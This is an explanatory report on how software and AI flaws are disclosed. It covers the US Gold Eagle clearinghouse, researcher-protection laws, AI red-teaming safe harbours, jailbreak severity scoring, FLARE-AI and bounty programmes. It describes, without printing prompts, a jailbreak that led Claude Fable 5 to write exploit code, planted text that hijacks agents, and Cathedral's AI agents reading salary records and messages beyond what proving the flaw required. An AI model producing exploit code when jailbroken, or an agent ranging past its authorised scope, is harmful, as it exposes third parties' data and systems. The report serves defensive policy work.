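The newest US coordinating body is Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities that AI tools find. It was set up under an executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Section 2(d) gave the Treasury 30 days to create a clearinghouse in consultation with CISA, the National Security Agency and the national cyber director. Its tasks are to find and validate flaws, coordinate fixes, and keep participants from scanning the same software twice. The White House announced the launch on 14 July.

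Early descriptions of how reports would move through the system differed. *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026) summarises CISA's later account, in which AI-generated reports go first to Gold Eagle. It checks them and removes duplicates, and those that meet the requirements for coordinated disclosure become cases in VINCE. Analysts then work with the vendor or maintainer in the usual way. Mondaq notes that CISA asks finders to keep sending conventional reports straight to VINCE. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* adds that government and industry engineers will help write fixes.

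The order relies on voluntary cooperation from AI companies and infrastructure operators, and Gold Eagle can't make a vendor fix anything. At launch, SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted that the administration had not said who would run Gold Eagle from day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. CISA later said it was helping to run the clearinghouse. The order doesn't extend CISA's promise about spying to flaws that the clearinghouse discovers itself, which matters because the National Security Agency is involved.

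Companies also want to know whether sharing a flaw could expose them to lawsuits or regulatory action. GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* quotes Shane Barney, a former government security chief, who wants clearer legal protection for those who report. The main existing protection is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. A White House official said at the launch that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" without it. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026) reports that Congress has extended the law only to 11 December 2026, while a House bill would keep it in force until 2035.

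Alex Stamos told Cybersecurity Dive that the clearinghouse was unnecessary because private companies were already coordinating well and Congress had given the government's part of the job to CISA, which he said the administration should restaff. Three private projects had started within a few months: Akrites at the Linux Foundation, Athena at Chainguard, and Lightwell at IBM and Red Hat. Katie Moussouris, who served on the Cyber Safety Review Board, was more hopeful about the idea but doubted that the Treasury had the necessary expertise or relationships. Finders and maintainers have dealt with CERT/CC for decades but have no such history with the Treasury.

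Moussouris also warned that CERT/CC lacked the money for enough analysts. MeriTalk's *CISA Official* reports that by late October Gold Eagle was preparing for hundreds of thousands of cases. If 200,000 arrived in a year and the AI filter removed 99% of them, people would still have to handle 2,000, or about eight per working day. Each could take months of correspondence. The filter would also have to be very reliable, because wrongly discarding one serious flaw could outweigh all the time saved.

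A central store of unfixed flaws would be a valuable target for spies and criminals. In November 2026 the Treasury disclosed that intruders had entered some of its systems, according to Cybernews' *Treasury, CIA, ODNI, FBI hacked*. Nobody has publicly linked that breach to Gold Eagle, but it makes the unanswered questions about data protection more pressing. Gold Eagle could reduce the danger by keeping exploit details only as long as it needs them for a case.

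In Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, Moussouris also objects that no central body can set one order for installing fixes that suits a hospital, a bank and a federal agency. Dan Lorenc of Chainguard would give the government the more modest job of telling people about a flaw and what they can do about it. This seems the most useful role for Gold Eagle, since the government knows more than most vendors about which industries foreign spies are targeting. Moussouris recommends measuring how quickly organisations repair flaws before and after the clearinghouse starts work, because otherwise nobody will know whether it helped.

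## Legal protection for people who test systems they do not own

In many countries, looking for a flaw may be a crime even if the finder later reports it to a coordinator. Taking apart a router one has bought carries fairly little legal risk, but probing a hospital's website involves using the hospital's computer, and whether that is an offence usually depends on whether the hospital gave permission. A good motive may reduce the sentence without making the act lawful.

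### How good-faith testing breaks the law

Computer-misuse statutes forbid access without permission, even if the intruder does no damage and steals nothing. In 2021 a German IT contractor was investigating a fault for a customer of Modern Solution, which makes software for online shops. The contractor found a password stored as readable text in the company's software and used it to open a database with details of about 700,000 shoppers. A court in Jülich fined the contractor €3,000 in 2024. It treated the password as a security barrier, although anyone who had the software could read it.

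Copyright law can apply even to a product the researcher owns. Manufacturers often encrypt the software in a device, and both American and European law restrict breaking such digital locks. A researcher who decrypts an infusion pump's software to look for flaws may therefore break the law without making any pirated copies. Many licence agreements also ban reverse engineering. Breaking a contract isn't normally a crime, but the vendor can sue.

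Trade secret law depends mostly on how the researcher learned the secret. In the United States and the EU, it is generally lawful to work out a secret by studying a product bought in a shop, but not to take it from a stolen document. In 2013 Volkswagen persuaded the English High Court to stop three academics from publishing weaknesses in Megamos Crypto, a chip that prevents thieves from starting a car. The academics had got the algorithm from a program sold online. The judge thought the program's makers had probably obtained it improperly, and worried that publication would help car thieves. The paper came out in 2015 with one sentence removed.

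### The law in the United States

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986 covers people who access a computer without authorization or exceed their authorized access. Prosecutors can bring charges under it, and owners can sue. For years, some courts held that a person could exceed authorized access just by using a computer for a forbidden purpose, which might have made it a crime to violate a website's terms of service.

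In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court rejected the view that using permitted access for a forbidden purpose violates the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a license plate in a police database that he was allowed to use only for police work. The court ruled six to three in his favor. It compared access to a gate that is either up or down, and held that the Act covers people who enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them.

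The court did not decide whether access is unauthorized only when a technical barrier blocks it, or also when a written rule forbids it. This matters a lot to testers. Suppose a bank's website shows customers their statements at an address ending in an account number, and a tester changes one digit to see whether somebody else's statement appears. There may be no technical barrier to this, but the bank's terms forbid it.

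In May 2022 the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. To qualify, researchers must act solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, try to avoid harm, and use the results primarily to make people safer. Looking for flaws to extort the owner doesn't count as good faith. Breaking terms of service is not by itself enough for a charge. Prosecutors must consult the department's computer crime section before charging anyone under the Act.

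Morrison Foerster's *Justice Department Revises Cyber Crime Charging Policy to Shield Good-Faith Security Research* describes the revised policy as making a longstanding informal position official. The department can still withdraw the policy without asking Congress. It doesn't bind state prosecutors, and Mondaq notes that it has no effect on civil suits under the CFAA. The lack of civil protection is a big gap because a vendor that wants to silence a researcher is more likely to threaten to sue than to call the FBI.

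Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits breaking digital locks, but the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions every three years. The first broad exemption for security research, in 2015, covered consumer devices, voting machines, cars and some medical devices. The 2018 version dropped the list of devices, and the 2021 version no longer required the research to comply with every other law. The Librarian renewed the exemption in 2024. It applies if the researcher acquired the device lawfully or has permission from whoever owns or operates the system. For instance, a hospital could let a researcher break the lock on its scanner even if the manufacturer objected. But the exemption doesn't protect the researcher from a claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), and it doesn't allow anyone to distribute tools for breaking locks.

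### Two transit cards in court

In the summer of 2008, courts in the Netherlands and the United States had to decide whether researchers could reveal flaws in a transit card. Both cases involved the Mifare Classic, a chip made by the Dutch company NXP. Transit cards in London, Boston and the Netherlands used the chip, as did access cards for government buildings. Its security depended on a secret encryption method.

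Researchers at Radboud University in Nijmegen worked out the encryption method and found they could copy cards. They told the Dutch government and NXP in March and planned to present their paper in October. NXP asked a court in Arnhem to forbid publication, claiming copyright in the method and warning that criminals would use the paper.

On 18 July the court refused to block the university's article. It doubted NXP's copyright claim and started from the right to freedom of expression in the European Convention on Human Rights, which a court may restrict only when this is necessary in a democratic society. The judge gave great weight to publishing scientific results and informing the public about a serious weakness. The university had also given NXP months of warning. The court considered that any damage to NXP came from making and selling a flawed chip, not from the article.

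Three weeks later, three MIT students were due to speak at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, about getting free rides on the Boston subway. They had met the transit authority only days earlier. The authority sued under the CFAA on 8 August, two days before the talk, and a judge ordered the students to keep quiet for ten days. They cancelled the talk, but the conference had already handed out their slides, and the authority had attached their confidential report to its own public court filing.

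On 19 August a different judge refused to extend the order. The authority had relied on a part of the CFAA that prohibits causing damage by transmitting a program or information to a computer. The judge thought this probably didn't cover giving a talk to people.

The Arnhem decision is the more useful guide to when publication is justified, because that court weighed the public's interest against the risk of crime, while the Boston judge mainly decided what one phrase in a statute meant. The Boston case also shows that a vendor can stop a conference talk with a ten-day order even if the claim behind it fails. The students might have avoided the lawsuit by giving the authority as much notice as Radboud gave NXP, though NXP sued Radboud anyway.

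### Countries that protect researchers

Some governments have since written down what a tester may do without the owner's permission.

| Country | Form of protection | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium | Statute, since 2023 | Report quickly to the owner and the national cyber security centre, do no more than necessary, and publish only with the centre's consent |
| Netherlands | Prosecutors' policy, since 2013 | Act in the public interest, and use no more intrusive a method than necessary |
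| Portugal | Statute, since April 2026 | Report at once, seek no economic gain and delete any data within 10 days of the fix |
| Germany | Draft statute of 2024 | Intend to report the flaw, and do only what is necessary to find it |
| Britain | Planned defence | Only scan, stop on finding a flaw and hold an approved accreditation |

The Dutch approach leaves the most to judgement. In 2013 a Dutch court fined the politician Henk Krol €750 for using someone else's password to open patients' files at a medical laboratory. The court accepted that exposing the laboratory's poor security served the public interest, but found that Krol had looked at and printed more files than this required. The practical lesson for testers is to open one record and stop. But someone who relies on a prosecutor's judgement finds out only afterwards whether they went too far.

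Belgium's statute gives finders more certainty but bars them from publishing without the consent of the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium. They therefore can't set a disclosure deadline, which is the best way to hurry a slow vendor. The centre can put its own pressure on the vendor, so the effect of this restriction depends largely on how readily the centre consents to publication. China restricts publication even more tightly.

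Portugal's exemption is in Decree-Law 125/2025, which took effect on 3 April 2026 according to the law firm Garrigues. Computer Weekly's *CYBERUK ’26* (2026) reports that the exemption allows for security work done without explicit permission, and for testers who go further than intended for a legitimate reason. The exemption rules out malware and attacks that flood a system with traffic. Infosecurity Magazine's *Portugal Revises Cybercrime Law to Protect Security Researchers* lists a ban on seeking economic advantage among the conditions. People may still draw their ordinary salary, but the ban could exclude a freelancer who tests a company uninvited and hopes for a reward. Bounty hunters who keep to a programme's rules need the exemption less, because they already have permission.

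Germany's justice ministry published a draft law to protect security researchers in November 2024, the same month the governing coalition collapsed, and parliament did not pass it before the election. The next coalition promised in 2025 to give researchers legal certainty. The CyberUp Campaign, a British group that lobbies for reform, already counts Germany among the countries that protect researchers, although the 2024 text was only a draft.

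### Britain's narrow proposal

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 has no defence for good-faith research. Computer Weekly's *Computer Misuse Act reform to move forward in National Security Bill* reports that police came to the door of Simon Whittaker, a security consultant in Belfast, after someone wrongly linked Whittaker's research to the WannaCry attack.

Ministers resisted change for years. Computer Weekly's *Vallance rejects latest charge to reform UK hacking laws* reports that the science minister argued in 2025 that a defence could create a loophole for criminals. But in December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, promised a defence, and in May 2026 the government announced a reform of the Act. The Record's *UK moves to shield security researchers in cybercrime law overhaul* reported then that there was no draft text yet.

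A week later, people briefed on the plan told The Record that the defence would apply only to scanning internet-connected systems, and that researchers would have to stop as soon as they found a vulnerability (*UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*). Researchers would then be unable to confirm that the vulnerability was real, which would add to the unconfirmed reports that maintainers already struggle with.

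The defence would also cover only British nationals accredited by the UK Cyber Security Council. About 300 people hold that accreditation, or 0.4% of the nearly 70,000 who work in the industry. They would have to do the tests personally, and the plan doesn't address tests by AI agents. The policy consultant Jen Ellis objected that such a rule would "criminalise the individual, not the act".

In response to the government's worry about loopholes, industry groups say that no country with looser rules has reported difficulty prosecuting criminals. They have an interest in saying so, but their position is plausible, because a criminal who sells stolen data or demands a ransom can't meet conditions like Portugal's. Conditions on conduct would exclude criminals more accurately than accreditation, which is weak evidence of what someone did on a particular day. They would also protect a student who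 reports a flaw properly. The Home Office told The Record that it was still refining the proposal.

The same reform would create Cybercrime Risk Orders, which could restrict a suspect's activities before there is enough evidence to prosecute. *Police Chiefs Cite TfL Hack in Push for Cybercrime Risk Orders* (Poireault, 2026) quotes Paul Foster of the National Crime Agency, who expects the orders in late 2027 or early 2028. Foster wants them for cases like that of a 17-year-old who hacked London's transport authority and twice broke bail. The orders make a good research defence more urgent, because a defence that applies only at trial wouldn't help a researcher in Whittaker's position who received an order while police investigated.

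### Testing AI systems through an account

A researcher can study a transit card in a laboratory without the maker's help. But most leading AI models run on the developer's servers, so a tester needs an account. The developer can end the research by closing that account, without going to court or giving a reason.

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney and others prohibited much of the research that had exposed flaws in their models. Testing whether a chatbot will produce hate speech, for example, means asking it for hate speech. They knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. The artist Reid Southen, a co-author, showed that Midjourney's image generator could reproduce copyrighted pictures.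 Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account, which cost the artist hundreds of dollars in lost subscriptions.

This evidence comes partly from informal conversations among Longpre, coauthors and their colleagues, so it can't show how common suspensions were. Longpre and colleagues note that it also omits people who were too worried to start. Much of the research they knew of used Meta's Llama models, partly because researchers can download those and test them without an account. If fear of suspension leads researchers to choose such models, the most widely used models may get less outside scrutiny than they need.

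The paper proposed two voluntary commitments. Under the legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue researchers who follow its disclosure policy. It would treat their work as authorized under the CFAA, make no claim under section 1201 and waive any terms that forbid the research. Under the technical safe harbour, it would try not to penalize researchers' accounts, offer a transparent appeal and restore accounts it had wrongly suspended. Both would cover research into any behaviour that the company's usage policy forbids, as well as into ordinary security flaws. A company could not be the sole judge of whether researchers acted in good faith, whereas Meta and Anthropic were under their policies at the time.

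Protecting researchers from account suspension is harder than protecting them from lawsuits, because a researcher and a criminal may type the same request. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or other trusted bodies could approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse. Alternatively, a company could review a suspension on appeal. They argue that a safe harbour wouldn't help criminals, since it protects only people who are later found to have followed the rules. Judging conduct afterwards works well for lawsuits but less well for accounts, because a later review can't take back dangerous instructions that a model has already given someone. Approval in advance seems better for research on weapons, and appeals should be enough for most other work.

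Even a generous promise from a company can't prevent a criminal prosecution, and in some places it is illegal to generate certain images for any reason. In 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended against a copyright exemption for research on bias and other harmful behaviour in AI models. It found that the obstacles to this research were mostly account bans and terms of service, which an exemption for breaking digital locks would not remove.

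Companies have adopted parts of the proposal. After reading an early draft, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though Longpre and colleagues thought the scope was still unclear. Anthropic pays for "universal jailbreaks", methods that get past its model's safety measures on many topics, but only people it invites can take part. In January 2026 HackerOne (2026) published standard terms for AI research that authorize good-faith testing and give testers legal protection. CyberScoop reports that the terms build on the Justice Department's policy and also cover AI safety research on unintended behaviour. The terms bind only the companies that adopt them, and permission to test does little to help a researcher whose account an automatic filter has closed.

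### Cathedral and Anthropic

In October 2026 a security startup called Cathedral told Anthropic that it had broken into the company's internal systems. Cathedral reported its findings through Anthropic's bug bounty, so it was not simply an intruder, but a dispute followed over how far a tester may go after finding a way in.

TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that Cathedral's staff tried for a few days to get into Anthropic's systems and failed. Cathedral's AI agents then got in within 12 hours through flaws in business software made by other companies. They reached meeting transcripts, salary and job offer details, and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed that the agents accessed a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, including contact details for some customers and partners. The agents did not reach its source code or stored models.

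The two companies disagree about Cathedral's conduct, according to Inc. Russia, a business magazine that summarised the Washington Post's article. Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with accepted practice, and had told the makers of the faulty software. Anthropic said Cathedral had broken the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it did inside the systems, and had exaggerated the danger to national security. Anthropic also said its monitoring had detected some of the activity before the report arrived, and that it cut off access the same day.

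The complaint about exaggeration should not affect legal protection. Companies and researchers often disagree about how serious a flaw is, and a researcher who could lose protection by overstating it would have good reason not to report it. Alex Stamos, who reviewed Cathedral's findings, considered them serious and thought Anthropic could have managed its outside suppliers better.

The complaint that the tester withheld information from the company is much stronger, if it is true. A company can't repair the damage from a test, or warn the people whose data the test exposed, unless it knows everything the tester opened and copied. Without that information, the company is in the same position as if a criminal had broken in, so legal protection should depend on the tester giving the company a full account.

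Legal protection should also depend on the tester stopping once the flaw is proved. Longpre and colleagues proposed rules requiring a tester who comes across other people's data to stop, report at once and delete any copies. One salary record would have been enough to prove that the personnel system was open. Companies do pay for tests of how far a real attacker could get, and Cathedral might reply that it needed to go further to show this. But companies normally agree on the limits of such tests beforehand, and the employees and customers in those records had not agreed to anything.

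Anthropic can permit testing of its own systems but not of a supplier's servers. If any of the faulty third-party software ran on a supplier's servers, Cathedral needed the supplier's consent or the protection of a law like Portugal's.

AI agents make all these limits harder to keep to, because an agent can open thousands of records before anyone looks at what it is doing. The people who run an agent should set its limits in advance and keep a complete log, and should lose their legal protection if they don't. A rule like Britain's, under which the researcher must do every test personally, would stop researchers from using agents at all, though criminals would still use them.

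## Reporting flaws in AI systems

Cathedral's agents got into Anthropic's systems through flaws in ordinary business software, and the software's makers could fix them like any other bugs. Flaws in a model's behaviour are harder to report. If a tester asks a chatbot the same question 300 times and gets a dangerous answer twice, an engineer who checks the report by asking the question ten times has a 94% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and may close the report.

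### Flaws that appear only some of the time

Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. A flaw in a model's behaviour is therefore measured by how often it occurs, unlike the Heartbleed flaw, which was either in a server's code or not.

Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) point out in *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* that people expect a model to make some mistakes. A spam filter's maker learns almost nothing from one junk email that gets past the filter, and even thousands may require only a routine update to the training data. But an easy method for getting any email past the filter is worth reporting. Other failures are unacceptable even once, and somebody has to judge each case separately.

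Testing can put a limit on the rate. If each trial independently fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that is consistent with a clean result, at 95% confidence, is the p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 / n

A tester who sees no failures in 300 trials can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%, but a popular chatbot with a rate just under that could still fail many times a day.

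| True failure rate | Chance that 300 trials reveal it | Trials needed for a 95% chance | Failures in a million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | About 300 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | About 3,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | About 30,000 | 100 |

By the same calculation, an attacker whose method succeeds once in 100 attempts on average has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300. The calculation assumes that the trials resemble real use. A tester who asks every question politely in English learns little about how the model behaves in other languages or with people who are trying to mislead it.

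Confirming that a repair worked can take more trials than finding the flaw. If a model gives a wrong answer 2% of the time, 150 trials will probably produce at least one. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate has fallen below 0.2% takes about 1,500 trials without a failure.

OpenAI (2026) offers bounties for safety flaws, including text that an attacker plants to take over a user's AI agent. To qualify, the takeover must work at least half the time. This rule saves reviewers' time, but an attack that works 10% of the time would still take over about 1,000 of every 10,000 agents that read the text. A few tries also can't show whether an attack meets the threshold. An attack that works 40% of the time has a 37% chance of succeeding at least five times in 10 tries, but only about a 3% chance of succeeding at least 50 times in 100. A useful report therefore gives both the number of tries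 and the number of failures.

The developer may change the model before anyone checks the report. Users often can't tell which version they have, and can't go back to the old one. Cattell and colleagues mention the lawsuit in which the New York Times accused OpenAI of training ChatGPT on its articles and gave examples of the chatbot repeating them word for word. The examples were hard to reproduce, and outsiders couldn't tell whether the newspaper had picked unusual answers or found a systematic problem.

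### Filters instead of patches

Retraining a model or filtering what goes in and out rarely removes a flaw as completely as one length check removed Heartbleed.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the repair of one reported flaw. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, that led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. The US government learned of their report and, on 12 June, imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone.

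Anthropic then trained a better classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks suspicious requests. It stopped the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless requests from programmers. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that access returned the next day.

If each attempt still had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says what gets through may be too vague to help an attacker, and it also looks for patterns of misuse, which should catch some people who keep trying. So the repair was probably adequate, though it made the system somewhat worse for honest users.

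Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the flaw was, and there was no agreed severity scale to settle the question. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* reports that Anthropic considered it a potential narrow jailbreak, one that unlocks only a specific behaviour. In Anthropic's tests, weaker models that were already available could find the same vulnerabilities.

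Anthropic has since published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, and is working on it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Reviewers score how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily attackers can get hold of it. The total gives a level from 0 to 4. Reviewers can raise that level, for example when no fix will be ready soon, but can't lower it.

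Unlike a basic CVSS score, a jailbreak's severity level depends on what other tools can do at the time. A jailbreak that helped a model discover the Log4Shell flaw would have been severe in December 2021 but would score zero today, because every scanner now detects that flaw. This is a sensible way to measure danger, but Anthropic had just used the same argument to defend itself, so somebody other than the developer should do the scoring.

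### Deciding what counts as a flaw

Cattell and colleagues define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope of a model's design. Under this definition, a company could reduce its number of flaws by promising less. The wider definition in FLARE-AI, which includes breaches of implied policies, makes this harder but leaves more room to argue about what a company has implied.

Facebook's moderation models show how such arguments can go wrong. They apply a complicated rulebook to billions of posts and are bound to make mistakes. Someone could collect 50 shocking mistakes and present them as proof of bias, even if the system's overall error rate was normal. Facebook could also dismiss a valid complaint by saying the system was working within its limits, and outsiders wouldn't have the data to check.

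Cattell and colleagues proposed "coordinated flaw disclosure", which adds an independent panel to the process used to disclose software vulnerabilities. The developer would state the model's intended uses in a model card, a standard document that describes a model. The finder would provide statistical evidence that the model fails to meet that description, and the panel would settle any dispute. A public list would record flaws, as the CVE list does for software vulnerabilities.

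At a public testing event at the hacker conference DEF CON in 2024, hundreds of testers worked from model cards and submitted statistical reports, and a panel ruled on disputes. The event showed that this procedure can work when everyone has agreed to it. Getting an unwilling company to accept a panel's ruling or share its data with the panel would be much harder.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and co-authors from 24 organisations, covered more of the practical arrangements. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) summarises its three proposals. Testers would follow a checklist for good-faith research and submit standard flaw reports. Companies would protect those testers and pay bounties for flaws of all kinds. A new coordination centre would pass each report to everyone affected by the flaw.

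The centre matters because a method that gets past one company's safeguards often works on other companies' models too. The finder may be the only person who knows this, and currently has to tell each company separately. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025), for example, asks finders to send a separate report to each affected organisation. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that filling in forms for a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

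### FLARE-AI

On 1 July 2026, Zhu and colleagues released FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting system meant to replace a day of paperwork with one form. Longpre and colleagues had first compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including AI developers, security coordinators and bounty platforms. They identified five problems and designed the form to address them.

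| Problem | What the comparison and interviews found | FLARE-AI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the right channel | Many AI researchers didn't know about existing channels, and only 3 of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports | A page listing 15 channels and when to use each |
| Unclear scope | Some systems took only vulnerabilities and others only incidents, and they classified harms differently | Any flaw is in scope, and early questions sort the reports |
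| Missing details | Forms had from 7 to 53 fields, but most left out details such as how the user reached the model | Six required fields and up to 30 in all |
| Little sharing | Eight systems coordinated with other organisations and nine had a route to publication, but there was little sign of developers sharing reports with competitors | One report for every recipient the finder chooses |
| Illegal material | Only one system gave guidance on child sexual abuse material, which can be illegal to possess even as evidence | Directions to the proper authorities, with no way to submit the material |

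Among the experts, finders asked for a short form because a long one would put people off. But developers wanted it to include the model's version, the finder's country and whether the finder had used the website, a direct connection or another company's product, because they can't reproduce a flaw without such details.

To satisfy both groups, FLARE-AI's form starts with three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The answers determine which fields appear next. Someone reporting a chatbot's wrong medical advice, for instance, doesn't have to answer questions about attackers.

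Once the report is complete, the finder can download it in a format that other organisations' computers can read. FLARE-AI also suggests recipients based on the models and the kind of harm in the report, and is designed to send it to all of them if the finder agrees. By default it keeps no copy, so it doesn't accumulate a store of unfixed flaws like the one that makes Gold Eagle a tempting target. It doesn't file the incident reports that some laws now require.

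At its release, FLARE-AI was still a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. Most of the evidence in its favour comes from earlier sessions in which security researchers used prototypes to report flaws they had already found. Those sessions exposed confusing terms and missing "unknown" options, which the developers corrected. Longpre and colleagues leave it to future research to measure how FLARE-AI affects the number of reports and the speed of triage.

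Making reports easy to submit may also create the problem that curl's maintainers had. If a careless report takes a minute to produce with an AI tool and goes to 12 developers, who each spend two hours checking it, it takes up 24 hours of their time. Security researchers warned Longpre and colleagues that reports differing only slightly in wording could flood the system, and suggested software that recognises similar reports. El Destape's *La herramienta que las tecnológicas no quieren que conozcas* also reports concerns about filtering out irrelevant reports, and about whether bodies with enough authority will back the project. A coordinator that checked each report once before passing it on would help reduce the time developers spend on duplicate and irrelevant reports.

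### CERT/CC and the incident databases

CERT/CC is the obvious candidate for that job, but its early AI cases did not fit the existing system well. In 2019 the firm Skylight Cyber found a weakness in a machine-learning malware detector. CERT/CC published a note about it, but the flaw never received a CVE identifier. A weakness in Proofpoint's email filter did receive one, although an attacker would have needed a large number of examples to copy the filter's model and exploit it. Cattell and colleagues knew of only one other CVE record for a machine-learning system. It involved a language model that let an attacker run code on someone else's computer, which is close to an ordinary software flaw.

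The Software Engineering Institute, which runs CERT/CC, now also has a response team for AI security. The team's head, Lauren McIlvenny, thinks many AI flaws have probably gone unreported, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. People who find a flaw often tell only one vendor and don't look for the same weakness elsewhere. FLARE-AI can send reports to VINCE, where staff from both teams review them and, if necessary, contact every affected company. The staff can also issue CVE identifiers for security flaws.

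Separate databases record other flaws and the harm they cause. The AI Incident Database collects cases reported in the news. The AI Vulnerability Database accepts submissions about security, ethics and performance, and MITRE's ATLAS covers attacks on AI systems. The OECD monitors incidents and hazards.

These databases are useful for learning what can go wrong, but they can't show how often it does. Journalists are more likely to write about a famous chatbot than about a hospital's scheduling software, and nobody outside the companies knows how many times people used each system without trouble. News reports also miss failures that someone caught in time. *Linux Foundation представила SAFE* (Antipov, 2026) describes a platform the Linux Foundation proposed in August for sharing these near misses as well as incidents.

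The databases also classify harms differently, so researchers can't easily combine them. This may improve with time. The CVE list got its standard categories of weakness and product names only in the mid-2000s, several years after it began.

### What AI companies pay for

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all pay outsiders for flaws in their software, but they treat flaws in a model's behaviour very differently.

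| Programme | Payment | What it covers | Main exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, public bounty | Paid | Infrastructure and code | Anything about a model's answers |
| Anthropic, model safety | Up to $35,000 | Universal jailbreaks that reveal detailed information on biological threats | Other harms and narrow jailbreaks |
| Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks | None | Jailbreaks of Fable 5 that help with cyberattacks | Other harms and models |
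| OpenAI, security | Up to $172,000 with bonuses | Software vulnerabilities | Model behaviour |
| OpenAI, safety | Up to $7,500 | Hijacked agents, leaks of company secrets and evasion of account controls | Jailbreaks |
| OpenAI, biology | $50,000 | Universal jailbreaks on biological threats | Other harms |
| Google, AI products | Paid | Security flaws and three of four kinds of attack through a model's input | Content that breaks its policies |

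OpenAI's top payment for security reports (Help Net Security, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, 2026) is about 23 times its maximum for safety reports (Briefly, *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*). A skilled bug hunter who can do both kinds of work has good reason to look for software flaws. Payments for universal jailbreaks have risen, though. OpenAI doubled its biology reward in July 2026, and Anthropic offered at most $15,000 in an earlier version of its programme.

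The best-paid work on jailbreaks also has the strictest confidentiality rules. Under Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), participants need the company's consent to disclose a jailbreak, even after Anthropic has fixed it. OpenAI also requires a confidentiality agreement for its biology programme, and both companies choose who can take part.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, object that confidentiality agreements can stop people who find flaws in AI models from discussing them indefinitely, and may stop them from warning other companies whose models have the same flaw. From January 2027, Anthropic will normally give other software makers 30 or 45 days before it publishes flaws in their products, but its own model safety programme sets no time limit on confidentiality. Because a jailbreak may still partly work after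 a repair, Anthropic has a reason to withhold the method, but not the fact that the flaw existed.

Anthropic's unpaid programme for cyber jailbreaks is much more open. Anyone can send a report without a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish after agreeing the date with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to government pressure over Fable 5. The programme shows that a company can accept reports of dangerous jailbreaks and still let the people who find them speak publicly.

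People outside these programmes can still write to the companies, though the right address may be hard to find. Anthropic's 2025 disclosure policy gives one email address for jailbreaks, and its May 2026 bounty rules give another. Google directs users to feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons but found no way to describe a method and received no acknowledgement. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, with evidence that its model would give instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply.

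Google argues that a disclosure programme is the wrong tool for jailbreaks because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave answer that a few examples are sometimes enough to block a whole class of jailbreaks. The Fable 5 repair, which took less than three weeks, supports their argument. Even when a flaw takes a year to fix, developers need a monitored channel for receiving reports of it.

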